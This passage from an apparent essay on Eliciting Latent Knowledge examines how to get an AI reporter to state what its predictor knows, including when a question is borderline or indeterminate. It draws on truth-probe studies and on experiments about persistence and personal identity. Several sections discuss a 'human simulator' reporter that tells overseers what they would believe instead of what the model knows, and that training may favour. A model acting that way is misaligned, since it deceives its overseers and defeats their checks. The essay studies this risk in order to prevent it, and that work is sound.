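Christiano and colleagues propose a more forgiving way to score an answer *A*. People see *A* alongside a generated alternative, *A′*. *A* gets a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than *A′*, and 0 otherwise.

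People who know that a thief cleaved the diamond and regrew both halves shouldn't judge any of the answers "yes", "no" and "indeterminate" to be unambiguously worse than another. All three answers therefore get a loss of 0, so the honest reporter no longer makes 4,000 extra errors. On an obvious theft, "the diamond is safe" still gets a loss of 1 when the alternative is "the diamond is gone".

Eliciting Latent Knowledge notes one limitation of its own approach. If the diamond stayed in the room and the reporter had given this a probability of 10%, that answer is not unambiguously worse than 90%, because an unlikely thing may have happened. The paper's solution is for the predictor to generate one specific scenario at a time, so that the reporter can give a plain answer about each one. Probabilities then come from counting those answers. This also suits the three-part answer. If 1,000 scenarios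 for Alice produce 500 clear survivals, 200 clear deaths and 300 copyings, the report is (0.5, 0.2, 0.3).

The loss also depends on the alternative. A reporter that outputs "it's indeterminate" after an ordinary theft should get a loss of 1, but it gets 0 if the alternative is just as evasive. So whatever generates the alternatives has to produce some direct answers.

More seriously, people can be confident about a borderline case because they don't know what happened. Judges who have seen only normal footage of the slow atom swap will think "indeterminate" is unambiguously worse than "yes". Suppose the judges are wrongly confident about 5% of the borderline questions, and the two reporters match the judges' verdicts on those at the same rates as before. The honest reporter still has a disadvantage of 200 errors, down from 4,000.

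Christiano and colleagues would train another AI to point out ways in which a judge could be wrong. Judges may often end up unable to decide, provided they remain confident in enough cases. Christiano and colleagues also suggest looking for the few labels that tipped training towards the simulator, and checking or discarding them. One could find these labels by measuring how much each affects the reporter's behaviour in situations where an honest reporter and a simulator would disagree.

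Even if all of this works, the honest reporter only ties with a human simulator, which also gets a loss of 0 on every question that people judge correctly. Something else has to make training select the honest reporter.

### A probe that needs no labels

One could avoid labels by looking for truth inside the model with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). Collin Burns and colleagues introduced one such method, contrast-consistent search, in the 2022 paper *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It trains a probe on pairs of statements that aren't labeled true or false.

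Each pair consists of a statement *x*, such as "the diamond is in the vault", and its negation. The probe converts the activations for each into a number between 0 and 1, giving *p*(*x*) and *p*(not *x*). Training minimises the average of

*L* = [*p*(*x*) − (1 − *p*(not *x*))]² + [min(*p*(*x*), *p*(not *x*))]².

The first term is zero when the two numbers sum to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. On its own it would allow the probe to output 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises the smaller of the two numbers. Here is the loss for some possible outputs:

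| *p*(*x*), *p*(not *x*) | What the pair could represent | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | Clearly true | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | A coin toss, or half true | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 |
| 0.2, 0.2 | Little belief in either | 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 |
| 0, 0 | Certainly indeterminate, for Field | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 1, 1 | Both true and false, for Ripley | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Only "clearly true" and "clearly false" get a loss of zero. The pair of values that Field would assign to a certainly indeterminate statement gets four times the loss of a coin toss. For a borderline statement at (0.5, 0.5), moving towards either "clearly true" or "clearly false" lowers the loss, and the statement's meaning doesn't determine which way it moves.

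In practice the push may be weak. A linear probe uses the same direction in the model's activations for every statement, so it can't move the borderline ones independently of the rest. If 1% of the pairs are borderline and all stay at (0.5, 0.5), they add only 0.0025 to the average loss. Some borderline statements may therefore stay near 0.5, but so could statements about which the model has no information.

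Contrast-consistent search also doesn't rule out the human simulator. The beliefs a person would hold about *x* and its negation are usually consistent too, so a probe that tracked human belief could get as low a loss as one that tracked truth.

Researchers still build methods on the assumption that every claim is either true or false. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, measure how likely a language model is to generate a claim after a prompt for factual statements (*q*₁) and after a prompt for non-factual ones (*q*₀). Their confidence score is

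σ(log *q*₁ − log *q*₀ + α),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and α reflects how common true claims are. On 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages, it had the lowest average calibration error of the ten methods they compared. In English, it gave a true statement a higher score than a false one about 78% of the time. With α at zero, any claim that is equally likely under both prompts gets 0.5. That could be because the claim is borderline or because the model has no idea.

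### Adding a third class

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that probes need a third option. They count a statement as true for a model if its probability under the model's internal knowledge reaches a threshold, and as false if its negation's probability does. If neither probability is high enough, they count the statement as "neither".

They criticise earlier probes, including contrast-consistent search, for placing truth and falsehood at opposite ends of one line. Such a probe has to classify a statement the model has never encountered as either true or false. They also object to training on human labels as if the model knew everything the labellers know, and to reading only the activations at the last word or punctuation mark.

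The paper's own probe, sAwMIL, looks at a whole sentence. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" has no truth value until "Latvia", so most of the sentence carries no useful signal. For each of three classes (true, false and neither), the method first treats each sentence as a bag of tokens (words or parts of words) and learns which few tokens distinguish that class from the other two. It then trains a classifier, using those tokens as examples of the class and all the other tokens as counterexamples. The method combines the results for the three classes into probabilities that sum to one. A final step, conformal prediction, converts these into a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A set with several labels means the result is uncertain.

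The datasets contain about 22,700 statements on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. About 6,250 of these are in the "neither" class, and they all use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

The accuracy measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. Probes trained only on true and false statements did moderately well at the last token and much worse on whole sentences. They often labeled statements about invented cities true or false with high confidence, even with an added rule that let them abstain. Asking the models directly didn't work well either, because they tended to give one answer too often. A simpler three-class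 probe did about as well as sAwMIL at the last token, but sAwMIL was better on whole sentences and on subjects it hadn't been trained on.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested whether models use what the probes find by shifting a model's activations along each probe's "true" direction just before the final word. They measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct word than that of a random one. The standardised effect was 0.439 for sAwMIL and 0.155 for a probe that takes the difference between the average true and average false activations. Another two-class probe reached 0.411, so most of this effect doesn't depend on having a third class. The "true" and "false" directions that sAwMIL found were far from exact opposites, which supports the criticism of placing true and false at opposite ends of a single line.

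### Ignorance or indeterminacy

The three probabilities have the same form as the three-part answer, but "neither" means something different. Suppose both thresholds are 0.9. After the blackout in the vault, the predictor gave 70% to the original stone and 30% to a glass copy. Neither probability reaches 0.9, so "this is the original diamond" counts as "neither", even though a jeweller could tell which it is. The definition may put the cleaved diamond in the same class, since on Field's account neither answer deserves much belief.

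The training data make it more likely that the probe detects ignorance, or merely unfamiliar names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad chose kinds of statement whose truth is easy to verify, which excludes borderline cases, and used invented names to stand in for facts a model couldn't have learned. They acknowledge that these substitutes need further validation. Statements about invented cities may not even lack a truth value. Bertrand Russell would have called the one about Staakess false, because there is no such city. If the probe is responding to names the model has never seen, it might not flag statements about "diamond" or "Alice", which are familiar.

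A better test would use only familiar words. It could compare statements that are definite but unknown, such as "Napoleon sneezed on his tenth birthday", with borderline ones, such as "a man who is 5′11″ is tall". A probe that classified both groups as "neither" would be detecting a lack of support. If it didn't classify either group that way, it might only be detecting strange names. For ELK we would want a probe that separates the two groups.

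Such a probe would still have to separate borderline cases from clear ones, and there is no obvious boundary between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when people discuss twilight, the borderline between day and night, they focus on clear examples of it and overlook the marginal ones. Someone collecting training examples will probably do the same, and then the training algorithm determines where the boundaries fall.

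### Indeterminacy from entropy

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, test another way to get a third number. They ask a model for the probability *p* that a statement is true and compute its indeterminacy as the binary entropy

*H* = −[*p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)].

*H* is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is 0.5.

This can't separate indeterminacy from ignorance, because *H* depends only on *p*. If copying counts as half survival, Alice's coin toss and her certain copying both have a *p* of 0.5, so *H* is 1 for both. If copying counts as death, certain copying has an *H* of 0, even though it is the most indeterminate outcome. On the mixed forecast of (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), counting copying as half survival gives *p* = 0.65 and *H* ≈ 0.93, although the chance of an indeterminate outcome is only 0.3.

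Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache prefer asking a model for separate truth, indeterminacy and falsity scores, each from 0 to 1, that need not sum to 1. They argue that language models otherwise lose information because the output layer forces probabilities to sum to 1. But those are probabilities for the next token, and the constraint doesn't stop a model from writing three numbers that sum to 1.6, as the models in their own experiment did.

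The experiment used one statement for each of five phenomena and gave each statement to four older OpenAI models five times. The average indeterminacy score was 0.865 for the example of ignorance, "the number of stars in the universe is even", and only 0.345 for the example of vagueness, "John is 1.75 meters tall, therefore John is tall". If anything, the models' "indeterminacy" scores mostly reflected ignorance. The prompt encouraged this because it had the models rate how far the truth value was "unknown, undetermined, or inherently uncertain", which combines ignorance with indeterminacy.

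It is hard to conclude much more from one example of each kind. The star example also isn't a case of pure ignorance, since it may be indeterminate whether some collapsing cloud of gas is already a star. The authors accept that their examples may not be representative and that the numbers partly reflect what the prompt allowed.

### How language models handle vague words

*VAQUUM* (2025) compares how people and vision-language models apply vague words such as "many" to pictures. The number of objects had the largest effect on people's ratings. For three of the four models in one analysis (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and Molmo), the probabilities they assigned to the words did not meaningfully depend on the number of objects, their usual size or the area they covered. Only LLaVA-OneVision showed something like the human pattern, and only for "many" and "a lot of". These models are fairly old, and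 newer ones may do better.

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models to convert eleven expressions of uncertainty into numbers. The models broadly reproduced the human pattern but gave words such as "unlikely" and "improbable" higher probabilities than people do. When asked for an explanation, each model became more consistent with itself but agreed less with the others. So if a reporter answers "unlikely", its overseer may infer a lower probability than the reporter would have given as a number.

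*Prompting from the bench* (2025) uses a design that could help with borderline cases. It takes 138 scenarios for which 1,346 people had answered "yes", "no" or "can't decide" about whether a term covers the case, and checks whether the probability a model gives to "yes" rises with the share of people who said yes. The paper concludes that large-scale pretraining isn't enough to prepare models for this kind of judgment.

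Whether a model uses a third answer depends partly on the prompt. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) gives models logic problems with and without an "Unknown" option, and varies the labels. One variation uses "Indeterminate" as a synonym for "Unknown", so this experiment doesn't separate ignorance from indeterminacy either.

*Neither True nor False* (2026) tests something closer to a real gap. If half the chairs in a room are red, people tend to reject both "the chairs are red" and "the chairs are not red". Models could answer "true", "false" or "neither" to each sentence. Depending on the prompt, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered "neither" to both sentences in at most 6% of scenarios, but called both false in 25% to 78% of them. In a test that allowed only "true" and "false", rejecting both sentences would seem to show that the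 model recognised the gap, but it rarely answered "neither" when that option was available.

Models may detect missing information more reliably than they detect that a question has no answer even with complete information. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on lists of preferences, with questions that do or don't have an answer. The difference in accuracy between answerable and unanswerable questions was smallest when the unanswerable question mentioned an item that wasn't on the list, and largest when every item was listed but the preferences didn't determine an answer. For example, if we know only that someone prefers tea to coffee and juice to water, we can't tell whether they prefer tea to juice. The cleaved diamond belongs with these harder questions, because the predictor isn't missing any information.

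*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) looked for sharp boundaries in how six models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters represent numbers. Cacioli put numbers in sentences and measured how far apart the resulting activations were. Activations for numbers on opposite sides of 10 or 100, where the digit count changes, were further apart than the numbers' size alone would predict. Cacioli found no such jump around 15 or 150, where the digit count stays the same.

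He had predicted a similar jump between cold and hot temperatures, at about 22 °C, and found none. This fits the idea that "hot" has no sharp boundary in these models, though the test would also miss a boundary at another temperature. Three of the models (Llama, Mistral and Phi) had the jump at 10 but couldn't reliably sort numbers into one-digit and multi-digit when asked. So a probe trained on activations like these could find a sharp line that comes from how the text is written and that the model doesn't use in its answers.

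## The ship of Theseus in experiments: how people apply old concepts to new cases

If nothing in the predictor settles whether the stone on the pedestal is the original diamond, the reporter could give the answer people would give if they knew what had happened and had thought about it. This wouldn't make the reporter a human simulator, because people who knew about a theft would say the diamond was gone, however normal the footage looked. But the proposal works only if people have fairly stable answers.

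### Two boats called Drifter

In the classic case, sailors repair the ship of Theseus by replacing its planks until none of the originals is left, and it still seems to be the same ship. Thomas Hobbes added that someone might keep the old planks and put them back together in the same order. The reassembled ship also seems to be the original, but they can't both be the ship Theseus sailed.

Rose, Machery and colleagues (2020), in *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, gave a version of the puzzle to 2,722 people in 22 countries. John builds a rowboat, names it Drifter, and replaces every plank over thirty years. He keeps the old planks and later builds a second boat from them, following his original plans. He has promised to lend Drifter to Suzy and Andy, who disagree about which boat that is. Suzy thinks it is the repaired boat, and Andy thinks it is the one made from the old planks. Participants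 had to side with one of them and rate how certain they were.

The researchers excluded 296 people who got a comprehension question wrong. Of the rest, 64% sided with Suzy. That share was 82% in the Italian sample and about half in the Mongolian sample. In Colombia, where the participants were 56 indigenous Nasa people, 71% sided with Andy. People on both sides were confident, with an average certainty of about 79 out of 100.

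The study also included the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three puzzles whose tempting first answers are wrong. Among people who got none right, 76% chose the repaired boat, compared with 58% of those who got all three right. The high scorers were more divided, which suggests that reflection may not produce agreement. However, the test measures a general habit of thinking twice, and nobody asked participants to reconsider their answers about the boat.

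Rose and colleagues conclude that our concept of persistence contains two criteria, continuity of form and continuity of matter, and that people weigh them differently. They think the ship of Theseus is a genuine puzzle, though people can solve it to their own satisfaction. In *How to Test the Ship of Theseus*, Campdelacreu, García-Moya and colleagues reply that Rose and colleagues' tests don't establish that there is a puzzle. Dranseika explains their objection in *Two Ships of Theseus*: the data show that people disagree with each other, but not that anyone feels torn.

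Whether a reporter can answer John's question "Which boat is Drifter?" depends on how John himself judges such cases. If he has a firm rule that form counts for more than planks, the question has an answer, even if Andy would mean something else by the same words. If he is pulled both ways and nothing in his habits favours either boat, it has no answer. We can't tell from the study which of these is more common, because each participant made only one choice. Participants also couldn't answer "both" or "neither".

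Joshua Knobe, an experimental philosopher, argues that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly robust across demographic groups, even in studies that find statistically significant differences. In most of the places where Rose and colleagues collected data, more people chose the repaired boat, but usually by something like two to one, so many people disagreed.

### Raccoons, skunks and the closest candidate

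People agree much more about some other strange cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) describes Aristotle's distinction between accidental changes, which a thing survives, and essential changes, which it doesn't. The psychologist Frank Keil reported studies of a related distinction in children in *Concepts, Kinds, and Cognitive Development* (1989). In one of his stories, doctors dye a raccoon black, give it a white stripe, and put a sac of smelly stuff inside it, so that it looks and smells like a skunk. Kindergarten children mostly said it was now a skunk. By about age nine, most said it was still a raccoon. But children of every age tended to accept that a coffeepot made into a bird feeder had become a bird feeder.

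The older children seem to have followed a hidden rule. Presumably nobody had taught them what to say about surgically altered raccoons, yet they converged on an answer and treated animals differently from artefacts. A reporter that had learned the rule could apply it to an animal nobody had asked about. The rule would help less if the doctors also replaced the raccoon's insides, bit by bit, with a skunk's.

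For individual objects, the psychologists Lance Rips, Sergey Blok and George Newman proposed a more explicit rule. Rips explains it in the Association for Psychological Science's *Straat Science*. To decide which later object is identical to an earlier one, people make two comparisons:

1. They find the objects that are close enough to the original to be contenders, where closeness depends on causal connections.
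2. They pick the contender that is closer than all the others.

If John had thrown his old planks away, the repaired boat would be the only candidate and would easily count as Drifter. Once he builds the second boat, the answer depends on how much weight a person gives to having the same planks versus a continuous working history. Rips and his colleagues fitted a quantitative version of this process to people's judgments about stories of transformed objects.

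The model explains how people could share a procedure and still disagree about the boat. But an AI reporting on such cases also needs to know the weights, which it could learn if they are stable for each person. They might instead change with the story. Rose and colleagues mention a reviewer's suggestion that Suzy and Andy's plan to take the boat out may have influenced people. If the weights do change in this way, "the rule" partly describes what people happened to notice.

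### One man on two planets

Alice's two copies have equally good claims to be her, so neither is closer to her than the other. If the double comparison is taken literally, neither copy is Alice. Many philosophers would also give this answer.

Weaver and Turri's *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* describes an experiment in which Rips, Blok and Newman asked adults to imagine an animal inside a device that made two duplicates of it and destroyed the original's matter. Many participants judged that both resulting animals were the original. Rips later found similar judgments about an iceberg that splits in two, and other researchers found them in children aged five and six.

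Weaver and Turri ran six experiments, each with 100 to 154 US residents recruited online, to find out whether people would say the same about a person. In the first, a man called Derek uses a teletransporter on Earth. In one version, he wants to visit his wife on Venus, and 86% of participants said that Derek hugged his wife while someone else hugged his mother. In the other, he wants to visit his wife on Venus and his mother on Mars, and a figure steps out in each place at the same moment. The next table gives the results for the stories with two Dereks. The middle column gives the share of participants who thought the best description was that Derek himself hugged both people or fetched both things.

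| Story | Derek did both | Derek was in both places |
|---|---|---|
| He visits his wife and his mother | 70% | 56% |
| Surgeons put half his brain into each of two new bodies | 73% | 51% |
| He fetches his clothes, or his children, from two planets | 78% | 81% |
| He stays there for a second, an hour or a week | 80% | 77% |
| His weight changes during the week | 77% | 88% |
| A shorter story with explicit times | 70% | 79% |

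In one version of the fifth story, the man on Venus gains five pounds while the man on Mars loses five. Participants were no less willing to say that one person had fetched both the shirt and the trousers.

Parfit was willing to say that a person could divide his mind during a maths exam, try two approaches at once, and reunite it to write down the answer, with both streams of thought being his. But he thought it would be intolerable to say that one person could have two bodies that could live at opposite ends of the earth. Weaver and Turri's participants mostly didn't reject that idea.

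The results for the brain operation are less decisive than the table suggests. Participants rated the explicit claim that Derek's wife and mother were both hugging Derek, "the same person who just underwent a brain transplant procedure", at an average of 3.82 on a six-point scale, not significantly above the midpoint of 3.5. The first two experiments also asked where Derek was at the end of the story, and only a little over half of participants put him in both places. Later experiments asked whether he was in each place "at any point", which is easier to accept. The sixth experiment best addresses this worry, because its story stated the times and 88% still agreed that the same person had fetched both garments.

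A stable majority, at least among Americans who answer surveys online, does seem to think the original person is both copies. This view is inconvenient. If Alice is both copies, her executor should presumably give both of them the keys to her flat, and the answers to "Is Alice in Paris?" and "Is Alice in London?" can both be yes at the same moment. A reporter could consistently treat a person as something like a song, which can play in two rooms at once, but it is far from clear that people who say Derek hugged both women would accept everything that follows from that.

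Philosophers don't have a majority view even when there is only one copy. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers whether a teletransporter that builds the traveller out of new matter brings death or survival. About 40% favoured death and about 35% survival. They could also answer that there was no fact of the matter or that they were undecided. If philosophers have thought about the question for longer than most people, the extra thought hasn't brought them to agreement.

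### Who feels the pain?

The same person can also give answers that are hard to reconcile. In 1970 the philosopher Bernard Williams described two cases. In the first, two people's memories and characters swap bodies, and it seems natural to say that each person goes with their memories. In the second, someone tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow, but that all your memories and character traits will be removed first. It seems natural to be afraid, which suggests that you expect to survive without them.

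Nichols and Bruno, in *Intuitions about personal identity*, found that framing affects whether people think a self can continue without its psychological characteristics. When surgeons in a story transplanted Jim's brain into another body, participants said the patient was still Jim if his memories survived, but not if the surgeons had erased them. *How Many of Us are There?*, by Tierney, Howard and colleagues, reports that in the same research, more than 70% of participants mentioned psychological factors when asked what a future person would need in order to be them. More than 80% denied that this person could be them without any of their memories. But when participants imagined an operation that would permanently remove their thoughts, memories and personality traits, followed by a series of painful injections, they overwhelmingly agreed that "you will feel the pain".

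Tierney and colleagues think people have at least two criteria for being the same person over time, one based on psychological traits and another closer to following a living body. To test this, they had people recruited online read either that a person's core identity changes a great deal after college or that it barely changes. Those who read that it changes a great deal thought they deserved less punishment for cheating on an exam a year ago, but not for cheating last week. The texts did not significantly affect how anxious people felt about a root canal in a week or a year. Apparently people consider psychological traits when they think about blame but not when they imagine pain.

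If that is right, some questions about survival are closer to "Is the diamond hot?" than to the question about the cleaved diamond. Each criterion gives an answer, and the overseer's reason for asking may show which answer she needs. A reporter could say both that the patient will feel the needle and that she will remember nothing of her life. An overseer deciding whether to order an anaesthetic could then act on the first fact.

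A less interesting explanation for some of the apparent conflict is that people may be switching between two meanings of "the same person". The phrase can mean one and the same individual (numerical identity) or someone whose character hasn't changed much (qualitative identity). *Folk concepts of person and identity*, a response to Nichols and Bruno, raises doubts about whether current experiments adequately separate the two, and presents new evidence that people don't consider psychological continuity necessary for identity.

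### A kind Gage and a cruel Gage

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman. Shoemaker and Tobia write in *Personal Identity* that he was sitting in a chair and talking when the doctor arrived half an hour later. But his character changed, and people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". Philosophers have often taken this as evidence that a big enough change of character seems to end a person's existence.

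In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) suspected that the direction of a change mattered as well as its size. He told half of his 140 participants about a kind Phineas who became cruel, and the other half about a cruel Phineas who became kind. Participants then placed their view between two opinions on a scale from 1 (he is the same person, who has changed) to 7 (the original Phineas no longer exists). The average rating was 3.26 when he became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind.

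In a second experiment, Tobia used Parfit's story of a young Russian who makes his wife promise to give his land to the peasants even if he later changes his mind. The average was 3.63 for this version and 2.85 for one in which the young man wants to keep the land and later wants to give it away. Tobia counts the change in the original story as a deterioration, but someone who thought the young man's plan was foolish might see it as an improvement, and so might be more inclined to call the older man the same person.

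Research on the "true self" offers an explanation. People tend to believe that everyone is good deep down, so a change for the better seems to reveal who someone really was, while a change for the worse seems to hide it. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols found in 2014 that people consider moral traits more important to someone's identity than most other mental traits. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) found that people expected identity to change more after a loss of memories or widely shared moral beliefs, such as those about murder, than after a change in preferences or controversial moral beliefs, such as those about abortion. The more people thought a change would affect their relationships, the more they thought it would change their identity.

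Tobia's evidence is too weak to show that you can't know whether someone survived without knowing what is good. All of his averages were below 4, the midpoint, so participants leaned towards "the same person" even when Phineas became cruel. The moral change only affected how strongly they leaned that way. Tobia suggests that the direction of change might be part of what makes someone the same person, or that it might be irrelevant and distort our judgments. "He's no longer Gage" could also be an exaggeration, like "I'm not myself today".

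*One—But Not the Same* develops a related criticism with the story of a boy who grew up to become a general late in life. We might hesitate to call the general the "same person" as the boy, but by using "he" for both we have already described them as one individual. Tobia's question partly guards against this confusion, because the second opinion was that one person had died and a different one now existed. Still, if the cruel Gage were a new man, it would be odd for him to still have the old one's relatives and tax bills.

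Other critics accept the effect but don't think morality causes it. On a poster, Taylor, Kalbach and Rose report three studies in which they varied whether an accident victim, such as Stanley, a skilled hacker of bad character, kept his moral character and whether he kept his *telos*, or purpose. They found that purpose directly affected people's identity judgments but morality didn't. If they are right, Gage's cruelty may have mattered because people assume he was meant to be good.

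### The islanders' word for birds

All of these experiments assume there is something for people's answers to reveal. In 1982 the philosopher Mark Wilson published a story that casts doubt on this assumption. Jackman (1999) retells it in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*. On an isolated island, all birds fly and nothing else does. The islanders call these creatures "aves". One islander, Edwin, believes that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive.

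Suppose Edwin first sees a plane in the sky and calls it an ave without hesitation. When it lands and he sees that it is a machine, he concludes that some aves aren't alive. If he had first seen the plane parked on the ground, he would have said just as readily that it wasn't an ave. When it took off, he would have concluded that things other than aves can fly. Either way, he thinks he is using the word as he always has.

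The story supports an argument about what the word meant before any plane arrived:

1. Up to that moment, the islanders' usage is exactly the same in both histories.
2. They end up calling planes aves in one history and not in the other, and in neither do they make a mistake or change the meaning of the word.
3. If their earlier usage had settled whether planes are aves, one of these verdicts would have been a mistake or a change of meaning.
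4. So their earlier usage didn't settle it.

If the answer depends on the order of events, current usage doesn't determine it. Better brain scans or a complete record of every conversation on the island wouldn't help, because these would also be the same in both histories. The islanders are like the people who never distinguished mass from weight.

If Edwin had seen planes flying and parked on the same afternoon and thought it over, perhaps he would always have reached the same conclusion. In that case, at least one of the two histories contains a mistake, which he made by answering too quickly. Some words probably do work this way, but we have to check each one, and the boat study gives us little reason to expect it for "the same boat".

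Jackman concludes instead that later usage helps determine what a word meant all along. If the islanders come to call planes aves, then "ave" always meant "flying thing". In a real example he gives, naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" around 1820 for a zebra in Kenya, and a few years later "Chapman's zebra" for a different-looking one in what is now Zimbabwe. They later discovered that the two interbreed and shade into each other near the Zambezi. Jackman thinks that if they had explored the Zambezi first, "Grant's zebra" would probably have become the name of the whole species. The Kenyan zebras have striped feet and the Zimbabwean ones don't, so on his view, whether "Grant's zebra has striped feet" was true when said in 1820 depended partly on where naturalists explored next.

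Jackman admits that there is a strong inclination to think otherwise. His view also has an awkward consequence for a reporter on Edwin's island. If the future is already fixed, a predictor could find out whether planes are aves by forecasting how the islanders will first meet one. But a planner could make either answer correct by choosing whether to fly a plane over the village or park one on the beach. If the future is open, his view implies, as argued above, that nothing has yet settled the matter.

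Jackman limits which later usages could resolve the conflict. A resolution is available only if it preserves enough of the beliefs and applications to which speakers are firmly committed, and no rival preserves significantly more. For example, no order of events would make a coconut an ave. A reporter could therefore still give a plain answer whenever all the available resolutions lead to the same one, much as a supervaluationist does when all precisifications do.

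### Reporting what most people would say

Suppose a reporter outputs whatever it predicts most informed people would say. For Keil's raccoon, it would output "raccoon". Most adults would presumably agree, whether they met the animal before or after the surgery, so the majority answer is good evidence of a rule they share.

For John's boats, it would output "the repaired one" if it polled everyone in the study, and "the one made of old planks" if it polled only the Nasa participants. Neither answer would be based on a new fact about the boats. An overseer who saw the 64% figure might also mistake it for the probability that the repaired boat is Drifter, and wrongly conclude that inspecting the hull could settle the question.

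The prediction also depends on the question's wording. Before an operation that will erase a patient's memories, "Does a future person need any of your memories to be you?" would get a different majority from "Will you feel the pain?" For the islanders, the reporter would have to assume how they first encounter planes, and that assumption would decide the answer. The reporter can also influence the usage it is trying to predict. If Edwin had never seen a plane and the reporter told him that planes are aves, that might be his first encounter with one, and he would probably agree.

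"Most people in these countries would call the repaired boat Drifter" can be an honest answer, because it is a claim about people and the reporter has evidence for it. Shortening it to "Drifter is the repaired boat" is misleading. John might then lend Suzy and Andy the wrong boat by his own standards, when he could have settled the matter by deciding which one he had promised them.

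## A mirror-imaged dog: whether extending a concept requires knowing human values

John can decide which boat counts as Drifter because he knows why he made his promise. In 2022 Alex Flint, an AI alignment researcher, and his co-authors argued that anything else extending a human concept to a new kind of case must also know what people want from that concept.

Flint defended the argument with the example of a pet dog. Suppose a planner finds an operation that turns the dog's whole body into its mirror image, molecule by molecule. Every organ works as before. But many molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and the dog's enzymes no longer fit the forms found in any food on Earth, so it will starve even if it is fed. Is the dog healthy right after the operation?

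If the owner asked whether the dog could eat, the answer would be a plain no. But an owner who has never heard of molecular handedness has no reason to ask, and Flint points out that even an autopsy would show her nothing wrong. He wants the reporter not to extend "healthy" to this dog.

A mirror-imaged diamond raises no such doubt, and anyone would say it is still in the vault. Flint thinks this is because mirroring doesn't affect the qualities we value in a diamond. A reporter has to know that mirroring a dog kills it, while other simple geometric changes, such as moving or rotating it, are harmless. Flint thinks the reporter would have to know what we value in dogs.

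The diamond and the dog also differ physically, in a way a predictor could represent without knowing what anybody wants. A diamond's crystal lattice is its own mirror image, so the mirrored diamond will behave as it did before, but the mirrored dog won't. That doesn't fully answer Flint, though, because physics doesn't determine which differences matter. The dog's owner won't mind that its heart is now on the other side of its chest, but a dealer might mind very much if a serial number engraved on the diamond now read backwards.

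### The foreign pilot

Flint also gives a more ordinary example, from a paragliding event he attended. People there distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones, for legal and practical reasons. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The visitor could sensibly be classified in several ways. Someone worried about the law would group the visitor with the unlicensed pilots, while someone worried about crashes would choose the licensed group. Flint says the choice wasn't difficult, but people made it according to their goals.

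*What's a good ontology?* (2015) similarly argues that there is a checkable fact about how good any concept is, but only relative to a goal. For example, people who live among bright synthetic dyes may need more colour words than their ancestors did.

Robert Miles, who developed his version in conversations with Flint and others, explained why this matters for ELK. ELK is appealing partly because it seems to require an AI to learn human concepts but not human values. People train the reporter on value-neutral questions, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and then use their own values to choose between plans. Miles claims that a reporter can't learn from such questions how to extend our concepts to situations far from those it was trained on. When people face something new enough, they revise their concepts in ways that depend on values, which the training data leaves out by design.

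### From one extra yes to every yes

Flint and his co-authors tried to make this more precise by supposing that someone had solved the problem, and looking for an absurd consequence. They use these definitions for a yes/no question:

- *C* is a set of cases in which the question has a true answer.
- *E*, the easy set, is a part of *C* that people can recognise and in which they always answer correctly. In the SmartVault, it might contain the plans that use only one actuator.
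- A reporter is conservative if it never outputs "yes" when the true answer is no. It may output "no" when the true answer is yes.
- A reporter is helpful relative to *E* if it outputs "yes" in at least one case outside *E*.

An automated ontology identifier is an algorithm that takes a predictor and some labelled cases from *E*, and returns a reporter that is both conservative and helpful. It has to succeed only when the predictor "does useful computation", meaning that some simple function of the predictor's intermediate calculations would give such a reporter. (They leave "simple" undefined.)

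A helpful reporter outputs "yes" somewhere outside *E*, and if it is also conservative, that answer must be right. People can therefore add the new case to the easy set as if they had labelled it themselves. They can then train another predictor, perhaps on different sensor data, and run the identifier again with the larger set. They keep all the reporters and count the answer as yes if any of them outputs "yes". If *B*₀ and *B*₁ are the sets of cases where two conservative reporters output "yes", their union *B*₀ ∪ *B*₁ also contains only true yeses.

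Suppose *C* has ten cases. The diamond is in the vault in cases 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8, and missing in cases 3, 6, 9 and 10. People can label only cases 1 to 3.

| Round | "Yes" cases of the new reporter | Combined "yes" cases | Easy set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1 | 1, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 2, 5, 7 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 |

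The first reporter wrongly outputs "no" in case 2, but this does no harm because people had already labelled that case "yes". After the third round, no true yes remains outside the easy set, so the process has reached a fixed point and further rounds add nothing. The combined reporter correctly outputs "no" in cases 6, 9 and 10, so it gets all ten cases right from the three that people labelled.

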